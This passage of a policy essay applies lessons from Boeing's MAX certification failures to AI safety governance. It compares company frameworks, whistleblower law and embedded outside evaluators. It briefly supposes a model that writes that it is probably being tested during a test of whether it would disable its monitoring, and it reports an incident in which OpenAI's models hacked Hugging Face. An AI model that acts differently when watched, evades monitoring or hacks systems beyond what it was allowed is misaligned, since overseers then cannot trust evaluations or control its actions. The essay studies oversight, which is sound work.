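While the MAX was still grounded, Brookings, a Washington think tank, warned that delegation could cause similar problems in other areas of regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) applied the lesson to AI, using the MAX crashes to show the limits of mixing public and private regulation. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The paper proposed that governments require each AI company to hire a private regulator, which the government would supervise. This plan differs from self-regulation because the government would set the safety results that companies must achieve.

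In the market Clark and Hadfield propose, an AI company would still choose and pay its regulator. Boeing warned its managers against "shopping" for a representative who would agree, and an AI company could shop for a lenient regulator in the same way. Clark and Hadfield recognize the risk of capture and hope to limit it through the market's design. Congress is considering a related idea in a bill, the FRONTIER Act. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill because licensed outside experts would assess whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

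*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses Boeing to argue that AI auditors must be "genuinely independent third parties". It cites the pressure on Boeing's representatives and says that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the MAX's parts. That figure is doubtful, since the Transportation Department's inspector general counted certification plans and found that the FAA had delegated 87 percent of them. The argument does not depend on the exact share. Its bigger weakness is that independent reviewers can also lack the information they need. The FAA's training specialists were independent of Boeing but did not know how MCAS had changed, so they approved a course that left it out. An independent auditor at an AI company could fail for the same reason.

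*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) comes closer to the problem with MCAS. It argues that decades of successful collaboration led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of independently verifying its work. It also cites the FAA managers who overruled their engineers, but those disputes were about other parts of Boeing's aircraft, so the lack of verification better explains what happened with MCAS.

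*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) takes a more favorable view of aviation and recommends some of its methods, such as design checklists, to auditors inside AI companies. A good internal auditor at Boeing might have noticed that nobody had updated the certification plans for MCAS, but would have reported this to Boeing, and the FAA might still not have learned of it.

### Who decides under the companies' frameworks

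Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic replaced its May 2025 edition in February 2026, and Google DeepMind revised its February 2025 edition in September 2025. The 2025 documents divide authority in three different ways.

| | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) |
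|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged whether a model was safe enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who appointed and could remove the officer or group | No provision | Company leadership appointed the group for one-year terms | No provision |
| Who could overrule the decision | No explicit provision, but the board saw it before a release | The board | No provision |
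| Whom the officer or group could tell outside the company | No provision for individuals; the company would notify the US government about some models | No provision | No provision for individuals; the company aimed to tell governments about some serious risks |

Anthropic gave its safety officer the most power, because a release needed approval from both the officer and the chief executive. The decision also went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as safety officer. A co-founder is much harder to intimidate than a mid-level engineer, but Kaplan also helped lead the research he had to judge and owned part of the company. Boeing's choice of a vice president to run its ODA unit had the same flaw.

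OpenAI's safety group could only make recommendations. Google DeepMind relied on committees, and outsiders could not tell from its framework whose decision would stand if a committee and a product team disagreed.

### Testing OpenAI's framework against the Boeing findings

The failures at Boeing suggest six questions to ask about a framework:

- Who controls the officers' pay and can remove them?
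- Can they speak directly to someone with authority outside the company?
- Do they have to report a danger?
- What protects them from retaliation?
- Do the people overseeing them have enough staff and time?
- Would a penalty be large enough to change the company's behavior?

OpenAI's 2025 framework is the easiest to test because it gave the most detail on appointments. Leadership chose the Safety Advisory Group's members and its chair. Terms lasted one year, so leadership could drop a member who kept recommending against releases by not renewing the appointment, and the framework did not require it to give a reason. The framework also had no rule on members' pay. The 2024 expert panel found that Boeing's managers could still retaliate through their control over pay. Pay could be an even bigger problem at an AI company where employees own shares, because an officer who delays an important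 release may reduce the value of their own shares.

The group had no direct channel to a regulator. The closest substitute was the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could demand information from leadership. The board could also reverse leadership's decisions. A Boeing representative had nothing as useful inside the company. But the framework did not give dissenting members the right to take a dispute to the committee, so the directors might never learn of it.

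The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign site, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who became the committee's chair in 2024, is one of the two who don't. The committee's leader is therefore more independent than the overlap might suggest.

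Under OpenAI's framework, any employee could raise a concern about a violation, but was not required to. Boeing's representatives had a similar choice when they learned of the test pilot's slow response to MCAS, and they did not tell the FAA. OpenAI's group was supposed to receive the test results anyway, so it did not depend entirely on employees choosing to report concerns. But it could still miss a doubt that a tester had mentioned to colleagues and then dropped.

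For protection from retaliation, the framework referred employees to a separate company policy on raising concerns, and it set no penalty for managers who retaliated. It made leadership responsible for providing enough resources but set no minimum for staff or testing time. The FAA's Boeing oversight office had no such minimum either.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised corrective action if an investigation confirmed a violation, but a company cannot credibly fine itself. The framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly and met some other conditions. Boeing, by contrast, could not change the FAA's rules when it was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo.

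### California's whistleblower law

California law now covers some of these gaps. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not prevent them from reporting certain information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so.

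The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

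SB 53 deals well with a problem the FAA had in South Carolina, where it dropped a retaliation charge because its evidence was too weak. Under the act, an employee who sues has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. An engineer given a poor performance review would still have to link it to the report, but would not have to disprove every other explanation.

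The protection covers people who report, but does not require anyone to report. It would not stop a company from leaving an officer out of a decision because they had been difficult about the previous one, unless the officer could connect the exclusion to a protected report. Contractors and outside evaluators are probably not covered, because they are not employees of the developer.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the act's transparency rules, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a single evaluation program with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The maximum fine for one violation equals less than two days of that spending. As with Boeing, the embarrassment of a public case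 may deter a company more than the fine.

### A doubtful test result before a release

Suppose a company with rules like OpenAI's plans to release a model on Friday. Its framework requires a test of whether the model would try to disable the software that monitors it, and the model has passed. On Tuesday a safety officer reads the transcripts and notices that in about one run in ten, the model wrote that it was probably in a test. The officer doubts that the result shows how the model would behave outside the test. Designing a more realistic test would take two weeks.

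A safety officer might raise a concern about something a model wrote in a tenth of its runs. Colleagues might reply that models often write such things, that the model behaved well in the other runs, and that the framework only requires a pass. They may be right, but a concern about MCAS disappeared at Boeing in the same way. If the officer drops the matter, no rule requires anyone to record it.

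If the officer persists, the safety group may recommend a delay. The chief executive can reject that recommendation and accept the remaining risk. The officer can refuse to support the decision, but the company can release the model without the officer's signature. At Boeing, a manager who wanted an approval at least had to find a representative willing to give it.

The officer could try the board's committee, but has three days left and no right to a hearing. Going to the attorney general would be harder to justify, because a doubtful test is not obviously a "specific and substantial" danger and the company has technically done what its framework required. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the officer's legal position would improve if the company announced that the model had been shown to be safe on this point, but by then the model would probably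 be public.

A few changes to the framework would help this officer more than a general promise of independence. The company could require staff to record doubts about a safety test even after colleagues have answered them. It could also send any disagreement within the safety group to the board committee before a release, and let the committee impose a short delay. The people deciding would then know that an expert had questioned the test, though these changes wouldn't settle whether it was good enough.

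The timing in this example also makes the company's process look better than it is. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while the company is still using the model internally. It cites an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A test just before release could not have caught that, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A safety officer who has a say only over releases would also be too late to prevent such problems.

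### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. These arrangements could give a company's safety officers a well-informed outsider nearby, which Boeing's representatives mostly lacked.

Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and announced the details in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Many of the terms are quoted in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

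OpenAI's version, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), is more restricted. It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
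| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information |
| Who may publish | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | Transluce, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about redactions | Whether it considers them justified | Whether they affected its conclusions |

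Transluce now has editorial control over its report, and an unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee. Both arrangements are better than the terms OpenAI described a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those terms required outside assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, though they did not make payment depend on the results. Sending the committee an unredacted report addresses a weakness seen at Boeing, where information could stop with managers before it reached anyone able to overrule them.

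Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

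For that report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the redaction categories it described in October. The work began before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. The expert panel on Boeing faced a similar limit when the company marked its documents as proprietary. In both cases, readers have to trust the people who saw the evidence, so it matters who those people are and who chose them.

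Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The point about revocation is the most serious. The FAA could withdraw Boeing's authority at any time, but in METR's case the company being evaluated can withdraw the evaluator's access. Even an unpaid evaluator may therefore hesitate to be too critical.

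Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it directly and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. As at Boeing, who controls appointments and removal matters as well as who pays, and Anthropic does both.

At OpenAI, the rules on talking to employees may cause more trouble than those on money. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The officer with the doubtful test result therefore could not count on speaking to them in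 confidence. Boeing similarly made its representatives submit a summary of any conversation with the FAA.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators establish it independently. This rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. But some of the most important warnings about the MAX were doubts people expressed to colleagues, and this rule would make such doubts hard to publish.

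OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also lets assessors ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Google has also undergone outside assessment, though in a lighter form. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from a few exceptions it noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

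### Auditors and government evaluators

In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, Mowshowitz reports. Without agreed standards for this work, each company can largely decide what its auditors examine.

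Outside auditors would give a company's safety officers more support if the officers could speak to them without permission. But if the company selects and pays the auditor and decides which employees it meets, the accord could reproduce much of Boeing's ODA without FAA oversight. The companies' contracts with their auditors will therefore matter more than the accord itself.

Сизов reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. But those examiners work for a regulator with legal power over the bank.

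Placing government evaluators inside AI companies would address the main weakness of the voluntary programs. METR can learn a great deal about a company but cannot order it to do anything. The FAA's Boeing oversight office had ample legal authority but knew too little about MCAS. Resident government evaluators could have both authority and knowledge, but only if the government hired enough people who understood the models. They could also become too sympathetic to the company after years in its offices, as critics believe happened to FAA managers who dealt with Boeing.

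### Limits of the comparison

A Boeing representative's findings had legal effect, and federal law prohibited the company from interfering with them. An AI safety officer usually has only the authority the company gives them. The company can reduce that authority by revising its framework, or ignore the officer's advice and answer mainly to its own board. The officer is therefore in a weaker position than a Boeing representative was, even at a company whose managers behave better than Boeing's did.

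Some of the remedies Congress adopted after the crashes would not work for AI without a new regulator. The FAA now approves each new representative and assigns advisers to many of them, but no agency could do this for AI safety officers. Congress could authorize fines for Boeing supervisors who interfere with delegated work because that work belongs to the government, whereas an AI executive who overrules a safety officer is normally making a company decision.

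The two jobs also differ in how exact their standards are. When the FAA and Boeing disagreed about lightning protection on the 787, they had a numerical limit to argue about. AI companies have no standard that exact for most dangers. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* points out that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are difficult to interpret or to relate to a system's requirements. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

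Vague standards make it easier to overrule a safety officer. If the rule is that a risk must be "acceptable", an executive can claim to have weighed the risk differently, and an outside investigator would struggle to disprove this. Protection from retaliation is also less useful to officers who cannot show that their objection was correct. A safety officer at an AI company may therefore need better records than a Boeing representative did, including managers' reasons for rejecting the officer's advice.

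In one respect, an AI safety officer could be better off than a Boeing representative, who could not insist on a safety feature, such as synthetic airspeed, that the regulations did not require. An officer with a broad mandate could object to any serious danger, including one the framework did not anticipate. That freedom is valuable only if somebody has to respond to the objection. It matters in AI because new dangers appear faster than anyone can write rules for them.

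Aircraft and AI models also fail in different ways. Boeing spent five years certifying the MAX, and once hundreds were in service, correcting the design meant grounding them. An AI company can release several models in a year and can often change or withdraw one quickly, so a mistaken release may be easier to reverse. But its safety officers have less time for each decision, and a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A single large approval before release, as in aviation, would therefore miss part of the risk.

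Investigators of Boeing had internal emails, surveys and hundreds of interviews. There is much less evidence of this kind about people at AI companies, so the Boeing case cannot establish that their safety officers are under the same pressure. It is more useful for deciding which protections to put in place before anyone knows whether they are.

The remedies most likely to transfer are those that do not depend on a certificate, and AI companies could adopt them without waiting for Congress. A company could require its safety officers to report serious doubts, let them speak privately to its outside evaluators, and have directors who do not run its products decide their pay. It could also require developers to tell the safety team whenever they change a model after testing. Boeing failed to keep the FAA informed in this way about changes to MCAS.
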